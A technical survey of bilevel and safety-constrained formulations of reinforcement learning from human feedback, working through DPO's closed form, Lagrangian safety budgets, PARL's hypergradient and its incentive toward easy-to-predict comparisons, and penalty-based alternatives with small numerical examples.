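# Bilevel formulations of reinforcement learning from human feedback and policy alignment under constraints

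## Preference training, nested optimization and safety budgets

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores a response by how much people would like it. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. In this setting, researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

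Reinforcement learning from human feedback involves two optimization problems: finding the reward function that best explains people's choices, and finding the policy that does best by that reward function. Developers usually solve them in sequence. Several research groups have instead written them as one bilevel problem, in which the choice of reward function takes into account the policy it will produce. Other groups have kept the sequence and added a limit on harm to the policy problem, as in Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that trains a separate model of harmfulness. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) combines a bilevel formulation with constraints on the policy. All of this work uses a small set of mathematical tools, most of which are older than language models.

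### From comparisons to a policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples of the task to get the reference policy, π_ref. They sample pairs of responses from it, and human labelers mark the better response in each pair. Developers then fit a reward model to these labels. Finally, they initialize a policy π_θ, with parameters θ, as a copy of π_ref and train it to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

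Getting scores out of choices takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, it sets the chance that a person prefers y₁ at

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Maximum likelihood then supplies the loss for the reward model. Writing y_w for the response the labeler preferred and y_l for the other, developers minimize

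−E[ log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) ]

over the collected pairs. A pair in which the preferred response leads by one point adds 0.31 to the sum, and a pair in which it trails by one point adds 1.31. The reward model itself is often the reference model with one extra linear layer that outputs a single number.

The Bradley–Terry model gives every response one score, so it cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Real preferences sometimes do. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that drop the score and look for a policy that no rival policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. The bilevel and safety-constrained proposals mostly keep Bradley–Terry.

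For the last phase the objective is

maximize over π: E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The weight β > 0 sets the price of straying. Rafailov and colleagues give the reasons for paying it: the reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it saw in training, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

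This problem has an exact solution, and much of the later work leans on it. Take one prompt and divide the objective by −β, which turns the maximization into a minimization of

E[ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β ].

Now define a candidate policy

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

The divisor Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms of the candidate and substituting turns the quantity to minimize into KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The second term does not involve π, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is π_r itself:

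π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

The best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(score/β). Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under π_ref, and one scores a point higher. The best policy picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time when β = 0.1. A response that the reference policy never gives still has zero probability, whatever its score.

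*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) traces the formula to work by Peters and Schaal in 2007 and by Peng and colleagues in 2019. Training is still necessary despite the formula, because computing Z(x) requires summing over every text the model could write. In practice, developers use reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimization, to train a network that only approximates π_r.

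The formula also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

so any policy implies a reward function for which it is the best answer. The awkward Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference of their scores, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the remaining expression straight into the comparison loss and trained the policy on the labels directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Their method is direct preference optimization, or DPO.

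Because of the same cancellation, comparisons determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, even if the number differs between prompts. This is harmless for a reward, but not for a measure of harm with an absolute limit, because adding five to every score raises the average by five and may put a policy over the limit. Comparisons of which response is more harmful therefore cannot support a safety limit by themselves. The zero point has to come from another source, and in Safe RLHF labelers supply it by also marking each response as safe or unsafe.

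### Leaders and followers

In 1934, the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which one firm sets its output first and a rival sets its own after seeing that choice. The first firm can predict the rival's response to each possible output and choose accordingly. In a textbook version, the leader earns 2 million and the follower 1 million, whereas each would earn about 1.78 million if they moved at the same time. In 1973, Bracken and McGill formulated the idea as a mathematical program with an optimization problem among its constraints.

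Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming*, write the general problem this way. The outer, or upper, level chooses x to

minimize F(x, y) subject to F_i(x, y) ≤ 0 and y ∈ S(x),

where S(x) is the set of solutions to the inner, or lower, problem: minimize f(x, y) over y, subject to the inner problem's own limits f_i(x, y) ≤ 0. The outer player is the leader and the inner player the follower. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, give the example of a government that designs an incentive to use less fertilizer while farmers decide for themselves how much to spread. In machine learning the leader is often the person tuning the settings of a training run, and the follower is the run.

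A small example shows why anticipation matters. Let x and y be numbers here, instead of a prompt and a response. The leader minimizes (y − 1)² + x². The follower minimizes (y − 2x)², so it always chooses y = 2x. A leader that anticipates this substitutes 2x for y and minimizes (2x − 1)² + x² = 5x² − 4x + 1. The minimum is at x = 0.4, where y = 0.8 and the loss is 0.2.

If the leader treats y as fixed each time it moves, it can reduce only the x² term, so it moves x toward zero. The follower responds by lowering y, and the process repeats until the pair settles at x = 0, y = 0, where the leader's loss is 1. Neither player can do better there by moving alone, but the leader's loss is five times the lowest it could achieve.

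The difference lies in one term of the gradient. The derivative that counts the follower's response is the hypergradient:

dF/dx = ∂F/∂x + (dy/dx) · ∂F/∂y.

In the example this is 2x + 2 · 2(y − 1). At the origin, the part that treats y as fixed is zero, which is why the naive leader stops there, but the full expression is −4, so the leader should increase x. At x = 0.4 and y = 0.8, the two parts, 0.8 and −0.8, cancel. Stackelberg's leader firm is in the same position at its optimum. It would want to move back if the follower's choice were fixed, and its advantage comes from being committed to its move.

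Finding dy/dx is the computationally demanding step. *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. At the follower's optimum, ∂f/∂y = 0. Since this holds for every x, one can differentiate the equation with respect to x and solve for dy/dx. In the toy problem, this gives 2 · dy/dx − 4 = 0, so dy/dx = 2. When y is the weights of a neural network, the coefficient of dy/dx becomes a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight, and the method requires inverting it. For a model with billions of weights, this matrix is too large even to store.

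A bilevel problem can be nonconvex even when both of its levels are convex. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which each level, taken alone, is a convex problem with linear constraints that standard methods solve easily. One of those constraints forces the follower's variable to equal the leader's, and substituting it into the leader's objective leaves the leader minimizing −x², which is not convex. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general.

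The follower may also have several equally good answers. The leader's loss then depends on which one the follower picks, so the problem must specify how ties are broken. In the optimistic formulation the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, and in the pessimistic formulation it breaks them against the leader. Pujara and Sinha point out that the pessimistic formulation effectively adds a third level, since one must also search the follower's best answers for the one that is worst for the leader.

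The KL penalty mostly removes the tie problem in language-model training. Without it, two responses tied for the top score could share the probability in any proportion, and the slightest change in one score would move all the probability to one response, so the hypergradient would not exist. With β > 0, there is exactly one best distribution over responses, and it changes smoothly with the reward. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) proves this uniqueness for sequential decision problems with any strongly convex regularizer. The result applies to the policy's probabilities but not to the network weights, because many settings of the weights can produce the same policy. When β is small, the best policy is still differentiable in the reward but can change sharply. In the two-response example, its probabilities at a tie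 shift at a rate of 0.25/β per point of reward, which is 2.5 when β = 0.1.

RLHF can be written as a bilevel problem in which the leader chooses the reward function to minimize the comparison loss and the follower chooses the policy to maximize the reward. In the usual pipeline, the labeled pairs come from the reference policy and stay fixed, so the comparison loss does not depend on the trained policy (∂F/∂y = 0). Solving the two problems in sequence therefore gives the leader as low a loss as solving them together. The nesting matters once the leader's loss depends on what the trained policy writes. Shen and colleagues formulate RLHF this way, drawing the pairs from the policy in training, so changing the reward changes the policy and therefore the data used to evaluate the reward. PARL, a bilevel method for aligning policies, includes this dependence in the reward model's gradient.

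Shen and colleagues also connect their formulation to DPO. If each episode is a single step, the policy can represent any distribution, and the regularizer is the KL divergence, then the inner problem has a closed-form solution. Substituting it gives a single-level problem with the DPO loss, except that the preference pairs come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset. How well this reduction holds in practice depends on how closely a real network can match the closed-form solution.

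Cai and colleagues describe methods in which the language model, rather than the reward function, is the leader. The language model is therefore optimized taking the reward model's response into account, instead of the other way around.

### Budgets and multipliers

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process. An agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a threshold, and allows only policies whose expected total costs stay at or below the thresholds.

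For a language model the simplest reading is a process with one step, in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Let c(x,y) be the score of a cost model, a learned function that measures how harmful a response is, with higher values meaning more harm. The safety constraint is

E[c(x,y)] ≤ d,

and d is the budget. As an average it leaves room for some harmful responses so long as milder ones offset them. Papers disagree about signs. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, add their constant to the expected cost and require a total of at most zero, so their d is the budget with its sign reversed. Saxena and Aggarwal require a return of at least zero, which corresponds to d − E[c]. In Shen and colleagues the letter λ is a penalty weight on a policy that falls short of the best response, and has nothing to do with harm; their τ plays the part of β.

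The classic way to handle a budget is to give cost a price. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ (E[c] − d), with λ ≥ 0,

and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, maximizing L over policies is ordinary KL-regularized training with r − λc in place of the reward, so the closed form applies again: the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − λ c(x,y))/β). The task is to find the λ at which that policy just meets the budget.

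Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a full answer with reward 1 and cost 1, and a refusal with reward 0 and cost 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and β = 1. Without a budget, the best policy gives the full answer 73% of the time, so its average cost is 0.73. For a given λ, the full answer's reward minus λ times its cost is 1 − λ, compared with 0 for the refusal, so the policy gives the full answer with probability σ(1 − λ). A budget of 0.5 therefore requires λ = 1, and a budget of 0.1 requires λ of about 3.2. With a budget of 0.8, the unrestricted policy already complies and λ is zero. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best achievable objective falls as the budget tightens. At d = 0.5, reducing the budget by 0.01 lowers that objective by about 0.01 times λ.

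At d = 0, only the policy that always refuses meets the budget, and no finite λ produces it because σ(1 − λ) is always above zero. The Slater condition excludes such cases by requiring that some policy have an average cost of d − s for some s > 0. The multiplier is then at most the gap between the best objective under the budget and that policy's objective, divided by s. This follows because, when λ is the true multiplier, the Lagrangian's maximum equals the best objective under the budget, and that policy's Lagrangian value, its objective plus λs, cannot exceed the maximum. With a budget of 0.5, the always-refusing policy has s = 0.5 and gives a bound of about 2.4, while the true multiplier is 1.

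With that bound, an algorithm that searches for λ can confine itself to an interval without excluding the answer. When the leader also controls the cost function, a margin that holds for one cost function may vanish for the next, so Saxena and Aggarwal assume a uniform minimum margin that holds for whatever reward and cost the leader chooses. A single cap on λ, proportional to the largest possible reward and inversely proportional to the margin, then works for the whole run. The uniform margin is a strong assumption about a learned cost model, because a comparison loss does not enforce it.

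Most algorithms in this area are primal-dual methods, which alternate between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ. To update λ, they measure the policy's average cost, then raise λ if the cost is over budget or lower it, but never below zero, if the cost is under budget.

### Two kinds of constraint

The word "constraint" has different meanings in this literature. Shen and colleagues write that the lower-level problem "serves as a constraint for the upper-level problem", meaning that the policy must be the best response to the reward. Dai and colleagues use the word for the requirement that average harm stay within a budget. Rafailov and colleagues use it more loosely when they call the KL penalty a constraint, since the penalty is a term in the objective and sets no fixed limit on the divergence.

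To check whether a policy meets a safety budget d, one samples its responses, averages their costs and compares the result with d. Checking that the policy is a best response requires solving the inner problem, because one has to know how well the best policy does. *Linear Objective Problems* (2026) explains that, in general, once the leader has moved, limits determine which responses are feasible, and the follower's objective determines which of those count as best responses. A developer may loosen d by deciding to tolerate more harm, whereas a policy that falls short of the best response is an error of computation.

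A problem can contain both, and the solution then depends on which level has the budget. The toy problem shows this if we add the requirement y ≥ 1. If the leader must meet the requirement, the follower still answers y = 2x, so the leader has to choose x = 0.5 and incurs a loss of 0.25. If the follower must meet it, the leader can choose x = 0 with zero loss, and the follower has to answer y = 1. In preference training, putting the budget on the leader would mean shaping the reward until a policy trained only to maximize reward also stays within the budget. Putting it on the follower means that the policy's own training enforces the budget, whatever the reward. Saxena and Aggarwal put it on the follower, with reward and cost parameters at the outer level and a constrained Markov decision process at the inner one. Pujara and Sinha caution that when the follower has several best answers, some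 may satisfy the leader's limit and others may not, and that researchers often avoid such limits for this reason.

The budget's Lagrangian is itself a bilevel problem, and an especially simple one. The outer player chooses λ to minimize L and the inner player chooses the policy to maximize it, so the two levels share one objective with opposite signs. Zhang and colleagues show that the response term therefore drops out of the hypergradient when the inner optimum is unconstrained. At such an optimum, the derivative of the inner player's objective with respect to the policy is zero, so the derivative of the outer player's objective with respect to the policy is zero too. The slope of L in λ is then just d − E[c], with the cost measured at the current best policy. In the two-response example with d = 0.5 and λ = 0, the slope is −0.23, so the outer player raises λ without having to work out how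 the policy will react. In the toy problem, where the two objectives differ, leaving out the reaction increased the loss from 0.2 to 1.

Dai and colleagues use the opposite order, with the policy outside and the multiplier inside. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) notes that swapping the order does not change the answer in a zero-sum matrix game but can change it in a linear max-min problem. For the safety budget, the two orders give the same value if the Slater condition holds and the policy can be any distribution over responses. A neural network cannot represent every distribution, so the two values may differ when the policy is a neural network.

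The policy and the multiplier optimize the same Lagrangian in opposite directions, so neither update has to account for the other's response. Learning the reward and cost functions as well adds a third optimization problem, whose loss measures how well these functions fit human comparisons. Because this loss is neither the Lagrangian nor its negative, updates to the reward and cost functions must still account for how the constrained policy will respond.

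## Fitting the reward to the behavior it produces: PARL

A reward model learns from comparisons of particular responses, but training a policy on it changes the responses the policy produces. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this matters even with unlimited data, because the reward function that best fits people's choices depends on which policy produced the responses they compared. In work on simulated robots, researchers usually address this by training a policy on the current reward, collecting comparisons of its behavior, refitting the reward and repeating, as Paul Christiano and colleagues did in 2017.

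In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue that alternation minimizes the wrong loss. Each refit takes the latest comparisons as given, although a different reward would have led to a different policy and therefore to different comparisons. This is the naive leader's mistake in the toy problem above. *PARL* instead scores a reward function by how well it predicts people's comparisons of the behavior that training on it would produce.

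### A loss that depends on the policy

PARL deals with agents that act over many steps. A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions. The reward for taking action a in state s is r_ν(s,a), where ν stands for the reward model's parameters, and R_ν(τ) is the sum of these rewards along the trajectory. The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning:

θ*(ν) maximizes V(ν,θ) = E[ Σ_h γ^h r_ν(s_h,a_h) ],

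where h counts the steps and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. There is no KL penalty.

At the outer level, people compare two trajectories τ₀ and τ₁, and the label y records which one they prefer. Let ℓ_ν(τ₀,τ₁,y) be the Bradley–Terry loss from the previous section, −log σ(difference in score), with R_ν as the score. The outer problem is to

minimize over ν: F(ν) = E[ ℓ_ν(τ₀,τ₁,y) ], with τ₀ and τ₁ drawn from the policy π_θ*(ν).

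Chakraborty and colleagues write this as maximizing the log-likelihood, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. The parameters ν affect F by setting the predicted preferences and, through the inner policy, by determining which trajectories people see. In most bilevel problems in machine learning, the outer loss is an average over data that does not depend on the variables at either level, so standard algorithms and proofs do not apply directly here.

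Chakraborty and colleagues describe PARL as the first bilevel formulation of RLHF, but the earlier *Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) also has a claim to that. It too chooses the reward at the outer level and trains the agent at the inner one, and Liu, Bai and colleagues believed they were the first to bring bilevel optimization to preference-based reinforcement learning. Their outer loss measures how well the agent's Q-function, its estimate of the total reward that will follow an action, predicts the labels in a dataset of comparisons. The reward affects this loss by changing the Q-function, but the gradient has no term for the reward's effect on which comparisons enter the dataset. PARL adds that term. Later papers, including Yang, Gao and Yuan's *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024), adopted the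 policy-dependent loss.

### Deriving the hypergradient

Write ρ(τ₀,τ₁,y) for the probability of seeing a given pair and label. Then F is the sum of ℓ_ν · ρ over all pairs and labels, and both factors depend on ν. The product rule gives two sums. In the second, the identity ∇ρ = ρ ∇log ρ turns the sum back into an average that one can estimate from samples:

∇F(ν) = E[ ∇_ν ℓ_ν ] + E[ ℓ_ν · ∇_ν log ρ ].

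The first term is the gradient that alternation uses, and it improves the predictions on the current pairs. The second, which I call the response term, changes which pairs occur.

To evaluate the response term, break ρ into its parts. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state times, at each step, the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. Only the policy's probabilities depend on ν. The labeler's choice, once the pair is fixed, does not. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so

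∇_ν log ρ = Σ ∇_ν log π_θ*(ν)(a_h|s_h),

summed over every step of both trajectories. The reward parameters change these probabilities only by changing the optimal policy parameters, so the chain rule gives

∇_ν log π_θ*(ν)(a|s) = (dθ*/dν) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s).

The last factor, the score function, is easy to compute for a neural network. For the factor dθ*/dν, Chakraborty and colleagues use the implicit differentiation described in the previous section, starting from the inner optimality condition:

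∇_θ V(ν, θ*(ν)) = 0 for every ν.

Differentiating with respect to ν gives

∇²_νθ V + (dθ*/dν) · ∇²_θ V = 0, and so dθ*/dν = −∇²_νθ V · [∇²_θ V]⁻¹.

The mixed derivative ∇²_νθ V measures how the policy gradient changes when the reward changes. The Hessian ∇²_θ V, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the policy parameters, measures how sharply the inner objective curves. Its inverse converts the change in the gradient into how far the optimal policy parameters move. Substituting the result into the response term completes the hypergradient.

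Suppose the policy chooses between two responses, one of which scores ν points more than the other. Let θ be the log-odds of choosing the higher-scoring response, so that its probability is p = σ(θ), and add a KL penalty toward a reference policy that gives both the same probability. At the inner optimum, the mixed derivative is p(1−p) and the second derivative is −βp(1−p), so the formula gives dθ*/dν = 1/β. This agrees with the closed form from the previous section, θ* = ν/β. When ν = 1 and β = 0.1, the two derivatives are about 0.000045 and −0.0000045. The formula still gives exactly 10, but a program that estimated each derivative from samples and then divided could be badly wrong.

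### The algorithm and its guarantee

Chakraborty and colleagues propose A-PARL, an algorithm with two nested loops. The inner loop takes K policy-gradient steps under the current reward. The outer loop then treats the resulting policy as optimal, samples trajectories from it, evaluates the hypergradient at that policy, and takes one step on the reward parameters.

PARL's theorem bounds the squared length of the hypergradient, averaged over T outer steps, by a constant divided by T. As the hypergradient vanishes, the reward parameters approach a stationary point of F, which need not be the best reward overall. The proof sets the number of inner steps, K, to t + 1 at outer step t, counting from zero, so the inner loop grows longer as training proceeds, and 1,000 outer steps require 500,500 inner steps in total.

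Chakraborty and colleagues call this rate a sample complexity in the abstract, but their theorem states it in iterations. They assume access to exact gradients and second derivatives, which in practice must be estimated from trajectories. In *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) compare bilevel methods and list an iteration rate for PARL but no sample complexity.

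The theorem also needs the inner problem to be well behaved. Besides bounded rewards and smooth policies, it assumes that

- each reward has exactly one optimal setting of the policy parameters;
- the inner objective satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, by which the squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the policy's shortfall from the optimum, so that gradient steps cannot stall early and the error shrinks by a constant factor each time;
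- the eigenvalues of the Hessian stay a fixed distance away from zero, so that its inverse exists and stays bounded.

Chakraborty and colleagues say that uniqueness requires a tabular or softmax policy. They support the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with earlier results, including one for softmax policies. For the eigenvalue condition, they derive the Hessian for a softmax policy and have to assume that a matrix built from the policy's input features is invertible. Without a KL penalty, even the two-response policy fails all three conditions. If the better response scores 1 and the other 0, the inner objective is p = σ(θ), which keeps rising with θ and never reaches a maximum at any finite θ. The squared gradient is about 1% of the shortfall at p = 0.99 and about 0.1% at p = 0.999, so no fixed multiple of the squared gradient bounds the shortfall for every θ. The second derivative also shrinks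 to zero as θ grows. Adding a KL penalty gives θ a single finite optimum, and the other two conditions hold near it but still fail when θ is very large. The penalty also doesn't make the weights of a neural network unique.

The Hessian formula printed in *PARL* is also missing a term. The second derivative of an expected reward has one term containing the second derivative of the log-probabilities and another containing the product of the score function with itself, but *PARL* gives only the first. Adding the same constant to every reward reveals the omission, because this changes the printed expression but not the true Hessian, since every policy gains equally. Anyone implementing A-PARL from the formulas would need to restore the missing term.

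The size of the Hessian is a more basic obstacle. Saxena and colleagues left PARL out of their experiments because their policy network had about 2.6 million parameters, which gives a Hessian of roughly 7 × 10¹² entries. At four bytes each, these would take up about 28 terabytes, and their graphics card had 11 gigabytes of memory. One can approximate the product of the inverse Hessian with a vector without storing the matrix, but each outer step then requires several passes through the whole inner problem. Later researchers have mostly looked for ways to avoid second derivatives, such as the first-order penalty algorithm of Shen and colleagues.

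### Results on simulated robots

Chakraborty and colleagues tested A-PARL on three simulated control tasks: making a two-legged walker move forward, opening a door with a robot arm and pressing a button with the same arm. They did not train a language model. The comparisons came from a simulated teacher rather than from people. It picked the trajectory that earned more of the task's true reward, with some random choices, mistakes and short-sightedness added to make it more human.

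The experiments compared A-PARL with two baselines. PEBBLE is an alternating method that explores without a reward at first and later relabels old experience with the newest reward model. SURF adds automatically generated labels and altered copies of the data to PEBBLE. In true reward per episode, averaged over five random seeds, A-PARL came close to an agent trained directly on the true reward. It needed up to 63% fewer samples than the baselines. After half a million steps on the door task, A-PARL's policy opened the door, while PEBBLE's got stuck.

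These results support A-PARL as a method for such tasks more than they support the response term, because Chakraborty and colleagues did not run A-PARL without that term. They also report using first-order approximations in the experiments, so the algorithm they tested differs slightly from the one they analyzed. Finally, they limited data augmentation in SURF and acknowledge that it could have done better with more.

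*Meta-Reward-Net* also beat PEBBLE and SURF on versions of the same three tasks, without any term for policy-dependent data. Liu and colleagues found its advantage largest when labels were scarce, and on the walker and door tasks the gap between the methods narrowed as the number of labels rose from 100 to 2,000. Some of A-PARL's gain could therefore come from letting the agent's learning inform the reward, whether or not the gradient accounts for changes in the comparisons. Chakraborty and colleagues did not include *Meta-Reward-Net* among their baselines.

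### Pairs that are easy to predict

When people disagree about a pair, even a perfect reward model has a minimum average loss equal to the entropy of the labels, which depends on the pair and not on the reward model. This minimum is log 2, or 0.693 nats, if people split evenly, and 0.325 nats if they prefer one side 90% of the time. In ordinary reward fitting the pairs are fixed, so the minimum is constant and the only way to reduce the loss is to predict better. In PARL the outer level can also reduce the loss by steering the policy toward pairs with a lower minimum. Chakraborty and colleagues do not discuss this incentive.

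Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. Two are excellent, and people split evenly between them. The other two are much worse, one mediocre and one bad, and people prefer the mediocre one 90% of the time. Labelers only see pairs of different answers, the reference policy gives all four answers the same probability, and the inner problem has a KL penalty with β = 1. Under the true reward, which puts the excellent answers 20 points ahead, the policy almost always writes an excellent answer. Nearly every comparison is then between the two excellent answers, so the outer loss is 0.693.

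Suppose a reward ranks the mediocre and bad answers correctly but places the excellent ones 20 points below both. The policy then writes almost only mediocre and bad answers, and the reward predicts people's choices between them as well as possible. Its error about the excellent answers adds almost nothing to the outer loss, because labelers almost never see one. The loss is 0.325, which makes this reward far better than the true one by PARL's measure.

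The incentive also acts on small changes to the reward, even if gradient descent from a sensible starting point might never find one so perverse. Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, and people prefer A 90% of the time, which corresponds to a true reward gap of 2.2 points. With β = 1 and the true reward, the policy produces A 90% of the time. If labelers see two independent draws, 82% of the pairs contain the same answer twice and 18% contain one of each, so the outer loss is 0.82 × 0.693 + 0.18 × 0.325 = 0.627.

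At this point the first term of the hypergradient is zero, because the predictions can't be improved. The response term is about 0.05 per point of gap, so a descent step shrinks the gap. A smaller gap makes the policy write B more often, which produces more mixed pairs, and these are easier to predict. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.582 at a gap of about 1.1, half the true gap, where the policy writes A only 75% of the time. Alternation would converge to the true gap of 2.2, because the best fit to the mixed pairs doesn't depend on how many there are.

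The naive leader has the higher outer loss in this example, as in the toy problem, but still ends up with the better policy. This is possible because the outer loss measures how well the reward model predicts preferences, while a developer wants good answers. The case for PARL's objective is stronger when the reward model is too simple to fit people's preferences everywhere, because it then matters more that the model is accurate on the behavior the policy produces. Even then, the response term pulls toward easy pairs.

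The same term appears in formulas for language models. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) derives the gradient for training in which people rank several responses sampled from the current policy. The term multiplies the loss on a set of responses by the gradient of their log-probabilities, so a descent step makes sets with a high loss less likely relative to sets with a low one. A set can have a high loss because the model is wrong about it or because its responses are equally good, and the term has the same effect in both cases.

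The robot experiments are a weak test of the problem. A teacher that always prefers the trajectory with more true reward gives labels with no entropy unless two trajectories tie, so only the added noise puts a floor under the loss. Still, A-PARL reached high true rewards, so the incentive did not ruin training there. Saxena and colleagues later ran experiments with the same kind of outer loss, and they also countered the incentive by requesting labels for pairs on which several reward models disagreed. This favors pairs that are hard to predict, although it cannot add behavior that the policy never produces.

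PARL's general formulation includes an optional regularizer on the reward parameters in the outer objective, which the version for human feedback leaves out. A developer could address the problem by using this regularizer to keep the reward close to one fitted on a broad, fixed set of comparisons, which would include the excellent answers in the example above. How well this worked would depend on the regularizer's weight and on how broad the fixed set was.

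Adding a bonus for high value is less promising. *REBEL* (2023), from a group that includes Chakraborty and Bedi, adds to reward learning a term equal to the optimal policy's value, to account for the policy's influence on the data. The code for *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) has a similar term in its outer loss. Both terms measure value by the learned reward, so in the four-answer example, adding a constant to all the perverse reward's scores can make it match the true reward on this measure without changing its predictions.

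Another option is to hold the outer-level data fixed. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (2024) evaluates the trained policy at the outer level against a given distribution of preferences. Adjusting the reward then cannot lower the outer loss by changing which comparisons are used, but the developer gives up the fresh comparisons that motivated PARL.

The outer objective can also be something other than prediction, such as a designer's separate goal. In examples from Chakraborty and colleagues, a designer places a workbench so that a robot arm uses less energy, sets taxes for households that maximize their own utility, or moves the goal of a maze and incurs a penalty for moving it. In each case the outer objective directly measures the consequences of the inner policy. Preference training has no such measure available, which is why it uses a reward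 model. A possible substitute is how often people prefer the policy's answers to a fixed set of reference answers. In the four-answer example, a policy that wrote only mediocre and bad answers would score poorly on that measure, even if comparisons between those answers were easy to predict.

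## Avoiding second derivatives: penalty and closed-form methods

PARL's hypergradient contains an inverse Hessian, which for a large policy is too big to store and hard to estimate from sampled behavior. Some later researchers avoid it by letting the policy fall short of the best response and penalizing the shortfall. Others add an entropy term to the inner problem, which gives the best policy a formula they can differentiate directly.

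### Why the return is not convex

Most algorithms for general bilevel problems assume that the inner loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola. In reinforcement learning, the inner loss is the negative of the expected return, and Shen and colleagues point out that it is not convex.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 only if it makes the right choice twice in a row. It gets the first choice right with probability p and the second with probability q, so its expected return is pq. A policy that is always wrong earns 0 and one that is always right earns 1. Halfway between them, at p = q = 0.5, the return is 0.25. The loss, which is the negative of the return, is therefore not convex, because convexity would require a return of at least 0.5 at that point.

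At p = q = 0, both derivatives of pq are zero, so gradient ascent never leaves the worst policy. This changes if half of the episodes start at the second choice. The return becomes 0.5pq + 0.5q, and its derivative in q is 0.5 at the same point. Shen and colleagues prove a general version for algorithms that adjust the action probabilities directly. If every state has some chance of starting an episode, the improvement that the gradient predicts is at least a fixed fraction of the policy's shortfall, so the policy cannot get stuck far from the optimum. The fraction is 1 − γ times the smallest starting probability, which is tiny in a large problem. (The lemma prints the reciprocal by mistake, but a later proof uses the correct factor.)

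The problem is easier when a language model picks a whole response in one step. The expected reward is then linear in the response probabilities, and the KL penalty makes the loss strongly convex in them. The nonconvexity comes from the network that produces the probabilities.

### Penalizing the shortfall

Shen and colleagues replace the condition that the policy be optimal with a measure of how far it falls short. Their value penalty is

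p(ν,π) = max over π′ of V(ν,π′) − V(ν,π),

where ν stands for the reward parameters and V for the inner objective, as before. It is zero when π is a best response and positive otherwise. They then minimize over the reward and the policy together:

F(ν,π) + ρ p(ν,π).

Here ρ is the penalty constant, which Shen and colleagues call λ.

In the toy problem from the first section, the penalized objective is (y − 1)² + x² + ρ(y − 2x)². With ρ = 1, the minimum is at x = 0.33 and y = 0.83. With ρ = 10, it is at x = 0.39 and y = 0.80, close to the true solution of 0.4 and 0.8.

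If F varies by at most C, setting ρ = C/δ is enough to keep the shortfall at or below δ. A pair that minimizes the penalized objective does at least as well on that objective as any pair with no shortfall. Its advantage in F over such a pair is at most C, so ρ times its shortfall is also at most C, and the shortfall is at most C/ρ = δ.

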